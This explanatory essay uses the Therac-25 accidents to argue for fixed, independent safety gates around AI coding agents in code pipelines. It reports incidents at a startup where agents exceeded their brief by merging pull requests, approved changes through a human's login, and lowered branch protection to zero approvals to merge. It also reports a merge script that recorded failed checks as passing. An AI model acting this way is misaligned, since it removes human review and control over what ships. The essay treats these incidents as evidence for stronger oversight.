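# The Therac-25 accidents as a precedent for non-learned safety gates around AI coding agents

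## How code written by an AI agent reaches production

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six known massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its maker had left out hardware interlocks, which are devices that prevent a dangerous action until a safe condition holds, and relied on software instead. Some people now ask whether software companies repeat that mistake when they remove fixed checks around coding agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that use tools in a loop to edit files, run commands and propose changes to a program.

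These checks are part of a pipeline, the series of steps that takes a change from a request to software in use. Teams built most of these steps for human authors, but agents' changes now go through them too, often under a human's name.

### One change, step by step

A change starts with a task. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, a developer can assign one to the Copilot coding agent, which works in the background, opens a pull request, pushes its edits and asks for a review (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025). A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that stays separate from the main code until someone accepts it. An agent can also start work without a person assigning each task. In Willison's (2026) interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, two team members described a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that can watch a chat channel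 for bug reports and open a pull request for each one.

Few controls restrict the agent while it edits. The same two people recalled reading every permission prompt when Claude Code was new, but by July 2026 they used an automatic mode and one could hardly remember pressing "allow". Written instructions remain, but they are weak. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a London startup whose three-person engineering team Manji leads. The startup merged 786 pull requests between July and October 2026, and Manji associates 657 of them with agents. In August, an agent whose brief was to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections to agents from September and October, 35 existed only as text that a later session might not read, while a technical mechanism fully backed three.

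Automated tests come next. At Bashi AI these were static analysis (inspection of the code without running it), the test suite and a trial database migration, and their results fed one required check. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub blocks a merge until such a check succeeds or is skipped. Anyone with write access can set a check's status unless an administrator ties the check to one app. On 1 October, with GitHub's own enforcement switched off, a merge script at Bashi AI read a summary status instead of the required check and recorded four changes as passing, when three had failed and no run had started for the fourth.

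Agents also edit tests. In Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agent activity in public repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests that touched tests was 21% for Copilot and 63% for OpenAI's Codex, with most other agents in between. Adding tests alongside new code is good practice, but it also means that the agent writes part of the check on its own work.

The next step is review, where most teams rely on branch protection, a set of rules that GitHub applies to a chosen branch, usually the main one. The rules can require a number of approvals and cancel an approval if the code changes afterward. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how they can also protect particular paths. A file in the repository maps folders and file types to named people or teams, and an administrator can require an owner's approval for any change to those files. Approval from one owner is enough, even if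 the file lists several. GitHub reads the owners file from the branch that the change would be merged into, so an agent that edits the file in a pull request cannot loosen the rule for that pull request. Once merged, the edit could loosen the rule for later ones, so GitHub advises assigning an owner to the owners file itself.

The reviewer may be a person, an AI or both. On the Claude Code team, an AI reviewer reads every pull request, and code owners must approve changes to the most critical parts, including the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). For the outer layers of the product, the AI review is increasingly the only one. At Bashi AI, the rule required approval from an account other than the author's. One fairly typical change of 922 lines passed its tests, received an approval on its final revision and merged 0.7 minutes after the last step. GitHub recorded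 the accounts, the revision and the times, but there is no record of who decided to accept the change.

That gap was common. Agents at Bashi AI worked through Manji's GitHub login, and from 3 October to mid-October, 71 of 263 merges into the main branch (27%, excluding routine dependency updates) had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through that login. Some of those approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and others left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so the 71 merges cannot all be counted as changes that no person looked at.

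The merge makes the change part of the main code. Branch protection can still block it, but by default GitHub exempts administrators from the rules. At Bashi AI the agents used an administrator's login. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. For the next two days, under a recorded emergency change, scripts temporarily lifted enforcement for individual merges. Once enforcement stayed on, every merge into the main branch had both an approval and a passing test run on the exact revision being merged. The protection did not cover working branches, where an agent merged seven stacked pull requests in 58 seconds, six of them before their tests had begun. The combined change went through the full set of checks when it reached the main branch.

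Deployment puts the code in front of users. At Bashi AI, a push to the production branch deployed automatically, so nothing could stop a change after it was merged into that branch. Other teams add a step. GitHub can require a successful deployment to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, before it allows a merge. Claude Code's features go first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers, and reach the public only if enough of those users keep using them. A staged release limits how many people a bad change can reach. But this one selects features by how much people use them, so a feature with a rare and serious fault could still reach the public.

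### Kinds of gate

A gate is a check that can stop a change or an action from going ahead. Much review is only advisory. For example, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI reviewer in March 2026 that comments on pull requests but cannot approve them, leaving that decision to a person.

A learned gate uses a trained model to decide whether code passes. Copilot's reviewer has been able to serve as one since 1 September 2026, when GitHub began letting its approval count toward a repository's required approvals. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

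A non-learned gate applies an explicit written rule, gives the same result for the same input, and uses no trained model in the decision. For example, branch protection can block a merge when a required check fails. The tests behind that check do not always fully meet this definition. One test at Bashi AI passed or failed depending on the date, and an engineer found another that failed three of five local runs but passed the official run.

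A pause gate stops the work until a condition outside the agent's control is met, such as approval by a named person. One example is the code-owner rule on Claude Code's system prompt. The work stops under a fixed rule about file paths and resumes when a person judges that it should, so a pause gate can be non-learned in how it stops work but not in how it resumes it. The approval rule at Bashi AI was written as a pause gate, but it did not work as one for changes that agents could approve through Manji's login, because approval of those changes was within the agents' control.

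### Non-learned, independent, hardware

A classic hardware interlock, such as a door switch that cuts the power to a machine, has three properties that people often treat as one. It is non-learned, it acts through physical parts with no program in between, and it is independent of whatever it guards against, so a failure in one does not make a failure in the other more likely. Checks on software can have any of these properties without the others.

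| Check | Non-learned | Independent of the author | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door switch that cuts the power directly | yes | yes | yes |
| Relay that opens only when the control program tells it to | yes | no | yes |
| Branch protection whose settings the agent cannot change | yes | largely | no |
| Tests that the agent wrote for its own change | yes | no | no |
| AI reviewer built on the model that wrote the code | no | no | no |
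| AI reviewer from a different developer | no | partly | no |

The relay is physical and predictable, but a bug in the control program disables it along with everything else. Tests that an agent writes for its own change have a similar weakness. If the agent has misread the task, its tests will probably repeat the mistake and pass on every run.

Learned reviewers vary in how independent they are of the code's author. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer can now automatically examine pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent, and an author and reviewer from the same product may well share blind spots. Some developers try to make review more independent by using models from different companies. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, mentions having Claude and OpenAI's GPT look for flaws in each other's work. How much independence this adds is an empirical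 question.

Having a human reviewer does not guarantee an independent review either. One of the two engineers who answered Manji's survey uses agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings against real data and makes the decision. Manji points out that someone who works this way checks what the agent found and may miss what the agent missed.

Almost nothing in a software pipeline is hardware, and few people would support requiring literal hardware interlocks around a merge. The comparison with the Therac-25 therefore has to rest on the other two properties, which matter for different reasons. A gate should be non-learned so that people can predict and inspect what it does, and independent so that it still works when the author has gone wrong.

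### How much code takes this route

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any AI developer on its own use of agents. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged to production. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its attribution method has gaps and the remainder includes machine-generated files that no person typed. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Quantity is the relevant measure of reviewers' workload, however, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

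The number of separate changes has grown faster still. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merges a day in May and a figure of over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure looks like a peak, since the company's chart, as Willison describes it, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. At the peak rate, a change enters the code every three seconds, which is too fast for any group of people to read every change line by line.

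The share of agent changes that merge with no human reviewer is much harder to establish. In Amplifying's most recent count, for 16 July to 14 August 2026, 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. All were in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. An earlier count, in Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 pull requests from May and early June. The rise may be partly due to the mix of agents, since the later index lists a newcomer, ZCode, with a review rate of only 13%.

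Larger studies disagree with this count and with each other. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review on 61%. Of the reviews that existed, 59% came from AI reviewers alone. But in the subset of repositories that allowed a comparison between agents and people, 29% of agent pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human authors.

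Measured rates of human review depend on who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying counts only people other than the author, so when an agent works through a developer's account, the figures omit that developer's review, even if the developer reads every line before merging. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that whether agents' changes receive more or less independent review than human ones depends on how one classes the developer who set the agent to work. All these counts exclude private repositories, where some companies have deliberately dropped the human reviewer, as Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes. The figures can also overstate human review. If Bashi AI's repository had been public, the statistics would have included its 71 agent-submitted approvals as human reviews.

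## What failed in the Therac-25 and what its hardware interlocks had done

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons into a beam strong enough to destroy tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government company, brought it to market in late 1982, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Much of the precedent's force comes from their finding that an earlier machine in the same line had one of the same software faults, but its hardware kept that fault from hurting anyone.

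### One machine, two beams

Electrons reach only shallow tissue, so the Therac-25 treated deeper tumours with X-rays, which it produced by aiming the electrons at a target. The machine could give both electron and X-ray treatment, but they needed very different beams. In electron mode the current was low, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so the electron current had to be about 100 times as high to deliver a useful dose.

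A turntable moved the parts for each mode into the beam's path. One position held the scanning magnets and another held the target and flattener. Both of these positions had their own ion chamber to measure the dose. A third position, called field light, held a mirror and used ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would land. No beam was supposed to run there, so it had no ion chamber. According to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, the basic hazard of any dual-mode machine is a turntable in the wrong position. A beam meant for the flattener can then reach the patient without being absorbed by it.

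Simulations of one accident gave doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, concentrated on about a centimetre of the patient's back. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though a small part of the body can survive more, depending on the tissue.

### What the Therac-20's hardware did

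AECL had built two earlier machines with the French company CGR. One of them, the Therac-20, also offered both electron and X-ray modes. It was based on an older accelerator that clinics had used without a computer, and the computer only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation in the rest of the machine.

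AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Because the computer could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks. Software took over many of their functions, including checking that the turntable was in the right place before treatment.

Some interlocks remained. *Therac-25 software development and design*, another sidebar, describes a system for cutting power to the unit when hardware malfunctioned. The computer monitored this system, and the software blocked, paused or suspended the treatment depending on the fault. Three microswitches sensed the turntable's position, but they sent the computer a three-bit code, and the software had to act on it. Dose monitoring worked similarly, and the high voltage shut off only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds.

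The machine had physical safeguards, but most of them resembled a relay that opens only on a program's command. The power cut-off may have been more independent, but it was meant to catch broken hardware. In the accidents that investigators later explained, the hardware was following the software's commands.

### Six overdoses

Leveson and Turner count six accidents in about nineteen months.

| Place and date | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
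|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder | Unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 rads | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Unproven, possibly the counter fault |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and tissue death; survived after surgery | Unknown |
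| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | Editing race |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 rads when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Editing race |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

Investigators tied only the last three accidents to specific faults. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the 1987 one at Yakima. The machine had behaved similarly and the injuries were alike, but nobody proved the link.

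### The editing race at Tyler

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, and they shared memory without proper synchronisation. This allowed race conditions, in which the result depends on which task gets to the memory first.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. This was an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added that use of the return key before the first installation, after operators complained that data entry took too long. An experienced operator could now make the correction in a few seconds, which was fast enough to trigger the fault:

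1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line of the screen, the keyboard task set a flag meaning that data entry was complete.
2. The treatment task read the mode, which was still X-ray, and loaded the matching beam settings. It then began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and was supposed to watch for edits. But it looked for them only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The program missed any edit made during the later runs.
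4. The operator changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom line. A separate task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnets finished. The treatment task found data entry complete and moved on to the next phase, without reading the mode again.

The beam now had X-ray settings while the turntable was in position for electrons. The program stored the mode in two bytes, one for the beam settings and one for the turntable, and apparently nothing checked that the beam settings matched the turntable's position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, marked as verified, and the message "beam ready".

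After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the error depended partly on typing speed, and it had looked random only because nobody had recognised this. With practice Hager could produce the error at will, and AECL's engineers could too once he told them to type fast.

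AECL first responded with a letter on 15 April 1986 telling clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. AECL later changed the program so that the second flag stayed set until all the magnets were ready. It also had to fix a related flaw in the flag for completed data entry, which showed that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point but not whether it was still there.

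### The counter at Yakima

A different part of the program caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check how the patient was lying. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", but the turntable was still in the field-light position when he turned the beam on.

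A software interlock should have prevented this. While the machine waited for setup to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, changing a variable called Class3 on each pass. Any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position still needed checking. A second task read Class3 and skipped the check if the value was zero. Otherwise, it recorded a fault if the turntable was in the wrong place.

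The programmer had made Set-Up Test add one to Class3 on each pass, when it only needed to store a fixed nonzero value. Class3 was a single byte, so adding one to 255 returned it to 0, and the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, the program had no fault on record and the treatment went ahead. The full 25 MeV beam came on with no target in place and no scanning, and struck the mirror, which scattered it onto the patient.

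The mistake was small, but it was in the safety check itself. The repair was to store a fixed value on every pass. AECL had replaced a physical interlock with a software one that lapsed at regular intervals.

### Why the console showed a low dose

The dose display should have shown the overdoses, but at Tyler the console showed only 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested.

An ion chamber measures radiation by the ionisation it causes. The unscanned, high-current beam produced ionisation so dense that the chambers saturated and gave a low reading. Hager's chamber also saturated when he reproduced the fault, and he first measured about 804 rads. After he realised this and adjusted the chamber, he measured more than 4,000 rads, and AECL then measured 25,000 at the centre of the field. *The Operator Interface* quotes an FDA memo noting that the program did not tell the operator when the chambers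 were beyond their limits.

The beam that injured the patient also saturated the ion chamber that was supposed to detect it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards at once. A second chamber of the same type in the same place would probably have saturated too.

In the 1987 accident at Yakima, the console displayed no dose for the treatment. The turntable was in the field-light position, which left no ion chamber in the beam, so saturation does not explain the display.

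### Pause and suspend

The machine stopped itself during the accidents at Tyler and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the operator's manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that the code meant the dose was too high or too low.

The Therac-25 could stop in two ways. After a treatment suspend, the machine needed a complete reset before it could restart. After a treatment pause, the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing one key, "P" for proceed, up to five times before the machine suspended treatment by itself. Malfunction 54 caused a treatment pause.

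In March 1986 the Tyler operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed "P" to resume treatment. The patient had felt the first exposure and was getting up to find help when the second hit him. At Hamilton the operator retried four times, with the console showing "no dose" each time, before the machine suspended treatment. At Yakima in 1987 the operator pressed "P" once, and the patient received a second exposure.

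Canada's radiation regulator had already objected to this design. In November 1985 it told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, but AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), an account by a medical physicist, lists the machine's failure to shut down permanently among the causes of two deaths. Suspending treatment would have spared patients the second exposure, but the first was already a massive overdose, so a stricter rule for resuming could not replace an interlock that kept the beam off.

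### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the second accident at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20, which his centre used to teach students, had the same fault. Since its arrival, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses because of the same bug.

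On the Therac-20, the editing fault was only a nuisance because protective circuits monitored the scanning of the beam independently of the computer and kept the beam from turning on. The same fault was fatal on the Therac-25, which lacked that independent hardware. Accident histories rarely offer such a close comparison. Leveson (2017) also notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective, that the Therac-20's hardware kept these flaws from being dangerous. The comparison covers only the editing fault, since Leveson and Turner do not link the Yakima counter to the Therac-20.

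The interlocks also hid the fault. Nobody had traced the blown fuses to the software, and the Therac-20 had injured no one, so its routines seemed safe to reuse. AECL's engineers used some of them to handle electron mode in the Therac-25, apparently without the knowledge of the company's quality assurance manager. Leveson (1995) argues in *Medical Devices* that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software alone. The Therac-20's clean record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together, so it could not show what would happen without the interlocks. A gate that silently blocks bad actions can create the same false confidence unless someone investigates what it blocks.

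Computer scientists have since compared the Therac-20 and Therac-25 using formal models. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), the modelled Therac-20 has interlocks that stop the operator from firing the beam until the flattener is in place. The modelled Therac-25 lacks them and is unsafe. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) also finds the modelled Therac-25 unsafe when the operator selects the wrong mode and corrects it, but safe when the operator presses Enter too many times. These models are simplified. In the 2023 version, the dangerous correction is from electron to X-ray, the reverse of what happened at Tyler, so it reproduces the type of fault but not the actual sequence.

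The 2023 paper also shows that software can remove the race if the terminal blocks the fire command until the flattener is in place. In the model, this works as well as the hardware interlock. In the real machine, the check would have run on the same computer as the rest of the program and shared its memory. The turntable check that failed at Yakima was a software interlock of this kind.

### The numbers behind AECL's confidence

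In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it and combines their probabilities. According to Leveson, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as alpha particles.

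The tree nevertheless listed "Computer selects wrong energy" with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The report justified neither number. At best they were estimates of how often failing hardware would make a correct program go wrong. They could not cover a mistake in the program, such as the one that combined X-ray settings with the electron position at Tyler.

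After the accident at Hamilton, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected one of the turntable's microswitches. They found that an error in one bit of the three-bit position code could leave the turntable's position ambiguous, so they redesigned the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch. They also added a software check on whether the turntable was moving. In September 1985 AECL wrote to clinics that the new design improved the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000). In its report to the FDA, the company admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

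Leveson and Turner guess that AECL arrived at the figure by starting from a microswitch's typical failure probability of about 10⁻⁵. If an accident now requires a switch to fail in addition to everything else, and the failures are independent, its probability is 10⁻⁵ times what it was before. But this calculation assumes that a switch caused the accident, and it leaves out the software that reads the switches. Better switches don't help when the program skips the turntable check, as the Therac-25's did on every 256th pass.

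When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed the patient's heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because of AECL's modifications, and quoted the company's claim of a five-orders-of-magnitude improvement in safety.

### The remedy

Several people had asked for independent hardware long before AECL agreed to it. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install one. The Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to check the electron gun's current, and AECL called it redundant.

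In May 1986, after the accidents at Tyler, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL's first plan, submitted in June, would have fixed the editing fault, made the numbered malfunctions suspend treatment, and added a faster way to shut off the beam. The FDA agreed with the plan's direction but spent months asking for software documentation and a test plan. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software separately and together over many years.

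The second accident at Yakima, in January 1987, came from a fault that nobody had been looking for. On 10 February the FDA told AECL that its plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable, and asked it to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment with the machine. Canada did the same, and the restriction lasted until August.

The director of the FDA's Division of Radiological Products explained the reasoning in an internal memo of 18 February. The director thought the agency could not find every way the software could fail. AECL's repair might well correct the Yakima fault, but past experience gave no reason to think that fault was the last. The agency already knew of two more hazards. Some editing keys could start an exposure if the operator pressed them after typing the beam-on command, and a very low prescribed dose could make the program substitute a different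 value without telling the operator. The director could say that the plan would probably fix the problems found at Tyler, but not that the whole system was safe.

An interlock tests a physical condition that any dangerous failure of the type it guards against would violate, so its designers do not have to anticipate which line of code will fail. There were far fewer such conditions than possible bugs.

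AECL's final plan, issued on 21 July 1987, included more than twenty software changes, but two protections mattered most for the question of independence.

One measure in the plan prevented the beam from turning on when the turntable was at field light or between positions. It also tied X-ray mode to an interlock with the bending magnet, to ensure that the target and flattener were in place. A potentiometer gave operators a visible reading of the turntable's position. The turntable protection probably combined circuitry and code, though it is not entirely clear how much was hardware. AECL had announced a hardware interlock circuit in February, but the plan's March version listed a turntable interlock "in the software". In April the FDA found that AECL's description of the interlock circuit had confused high and low signals.

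The other was the single-pulse shutdown, which stopped the beam after one excessive pulse instead of three. The final plan lists a software shutdown and an independent hardware shutdown, and the FDA had asked for details of the software portion. In AECL's first version of the plan, the hardware shutdown was a new circuit board that worked without the program. The board compared the signals from the ion chambers with a fixed threshold and, after a high pulse, blocked the trigger to the modulator, which drives the beam's pulses. Only administrative staff could reset it.

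According to that description, this circuit took its signals from the same ion chambers as the software shutdown, so a sensor that failed to register a pulse could defeat both. With the turntable in the field-light position, there was no ion chamber in the beam, so protection depended on the turntable interlock. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. It is hard to see how a circuit that reads the ion chambers could have done so, although a treatment suspend would at least have prevented the second exposure. Users had also requested a fixed ion chamber to monitor dose and pulses. Halifax had installed one itself and Yakima was getting one, but the plan left it optional for other clinics.

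The FDA had also required a new safety analysis, for which an outside consultant inspected the most critical code. The consultant found no path that could lead to an error in beam shut-off or dose calibration, and AECL added no further interlocks for either. The inspection also found none in scanning or energy selection, but the code was too complex and the time too short to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore gave those two functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner consider this a conservative choice, though they doubt that any part of such a program is straightforward. The analysis still assigned one generic failure rate to every software event, which they compare to using one failure rate for every possible fault in a car.

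Ed Miller, who led the FDA's work on the case, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem. He was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophe if something went wrong. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a later review, also concludes that clinics cannot rely on software alone for safety.

### Gaps in the record

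No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about how AECL developed its software, managed the work or controlled quality, and had to infer most of it from letters and testimony. One person wrote the program over several years. He left the company in 1986, and lawyers could not establish what training he had. Many of the documents behind their article are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check it.

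The step-by-step explanation of the editing fault comes from AECL's description to the FDA. Leveson and Turner clarified it where they could and acknowledge that it leaves questions open. *Handout for CS 439* (2013), from a university computing course, calls its reconstruction of the same fault "our best guess". In 1985, AECL had dealt with a "cursor up" problem at the Marietta clinic and one other clinic, and believed that it had fixed it. Nobody can now tell whether this problem was an early sign of the fault that killed two patients at Tyler.

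The doses are uncertain as well. Clinics that simulated the faults measured very different doses, partly because the software set a different initial pulse rate on each machine. Accounts also differ on the number of victims. In *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills*, the medical physicist Moseley, who worked at AECL as a student, recalls five overdoses and three deaths.

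The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows which fault injured the first three patients, so nobody can say whether the Therac-20's interlocks would have protected them.

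## The case for independent gates that are not learned

Leveson and Turner concluded from the accidents that, as a general rule, engineers should treat software as a single component and never make it solely responsible for safety. No single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. A program that checks itself therefore counts as one safeguard, however many checks it contains.

The rule allows gates to be built in software. Leveson and Turner complain that the Therac-25 lacked independent checks, including software checks, that its software was working correctly.

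More testing would probably not have been enough. Ed Miller of the FDA pointed out that staff at the factory and in hospitals had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident, because the faults depended on an operator's exact timing. AECL's test of its fix for the editing fault also went wrong. The data it sent to the FDA seemed to show that the fix had failed, which AECL attributed to a technician's mistake in filling in the form.

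### From the Therac-25 to coding agents

The argument for keeping non-learned gates around coding agents needs roughly five premises:

1. Nobody can show that a coding agent will never make a dangerous change. Tests and track records only show how often it has made one so far.
2. Some changes do serious damage before anyone can revert them.
3. A short written rule can describe some of these changes, or a condition that must hold before they go ahead.
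4. A team can put the rule where the agent cannot alter or bypass it.
5. The rule blocks few enough good changes that people leave it switched on.

If all five hold for some kind of damage, a team that removes the gate puts the agent in the position of the Therac-25's program. The Therac-20's harmless fault shows that an independent check can work in a machine, but it is a much weaker guide to code, so the argument depends heavily on other evidence.

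People have mostly drawn the comparison in essays and forum posts, and no research paper appears to argue it in full. An essay called *Therac-25, LLMs and the Zen of Python* compares AECL's reuse of old code with using an LLM to translate a program into another language. In its example, Google's Gemini was asked to convert a short Python function that raised an error when a list was too short. The translated function returned the list unchanged, so a program that relied on the error would no longer detect the problem. Today's models would probably avoid this mistake. The essay argues more broadly that code depends on assumptions about its surroundings, which a translator may not have information about, but it does not propose gates.

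*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, uses the Therac-25 to argue against relying on human approval, because a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions stops paying attention and gradually loses the skill to supervise it. This argues against one kind of pause gate but leaves open whether a fixed rule would do better. The fuller case for fixed rules comes from safety engineering.

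### Why engineers can trust a simple check

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no errors. Its target was therefore to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is simple enough that engineers might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

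*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed why these two kinds of claim combine well. A channel here is a component that can bring the system to safety on its own. If two complex channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers cannot assume that both will fail together only once in a million. Experiments have repeatedly shown that programs do not fail independently, even when separate teams wrote them. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. The probability that both channels fail is the product of their failure rates plus a term for how far the same demands are difficult for both, and engineers rarely know that term.

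With a simple channel, they can ask a different question: does it have any fault that would ever make it fail? Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it has none. If pA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB.

The proof is short:

1. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect, since a perfect channel would have acted.
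2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the design and does not vary between demands. For someone who already knows pA, learning that the simple channel is imperfect gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail this time.
4. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

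Suppose an agent makes a certain kind of dangerous change in 1% of the cases where it could, and its team is 95% sure that a gate against such changes has no flaw. Then pA is 0.01, pB is 0.05, and the chance that a dangerous change gets through is at most 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

This is an average over the team's uncertainty about whether its gate is flawed. If 20 teams had gates like this, about 19 of the gates would never let such a change through, but the other might let through every dangerous change its agent made. A team with the flawed gate has no guaranteed protection.

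A learned reviewer that misses 5% of dangerous changes looks equally good, but its 5% is a miss rate. Multiplying it by the agent's 1% error rate is valid only if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors. If the reviewer missed 60% of this agent's errors, dangerous changes would get through in 0.6% of cases, 12 times the 0.05% that the multiplication gives. This is the best formal reason to prefer a non-learned gate. Nobody can plausibly claim that an LLM reviewer is perfect, so its users have to estimate how its failures correlate with the agent's.

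The bound depends on several assumptions, and software teams could easily break them.

One assumption is that pB, the probability that the gate is imperfect, is small. Simplicity makes it possible to establish that a gate is perfect, but someone still has to do so. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 down to 0.0001 credible for channels that have been thoroughly analyzed, for example by formal proof. An ordinary script in a code pipeline has had no such analysis, so even 0.05 may be too optimistic. The turntable check that failed at Yakima was only a few lines of explicit code. Littlewood and Rushby also hold that a single failure in final testing refutes the claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Software teams usually patch the flaw and keep the gate, which is sensible but gives them little reason to believe that no flaws remain.

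The bound also leaves out common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what safety requires. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

If C is only 0.001, the result in the example triples to about 0.0015. For highly assured systems they suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. An agent with an administrator's login can switch off the gate that guards against it, and then C may be the only number that matters. Scripts at Bashi AI switched off such a gate by setting the number of required approvals to zero.

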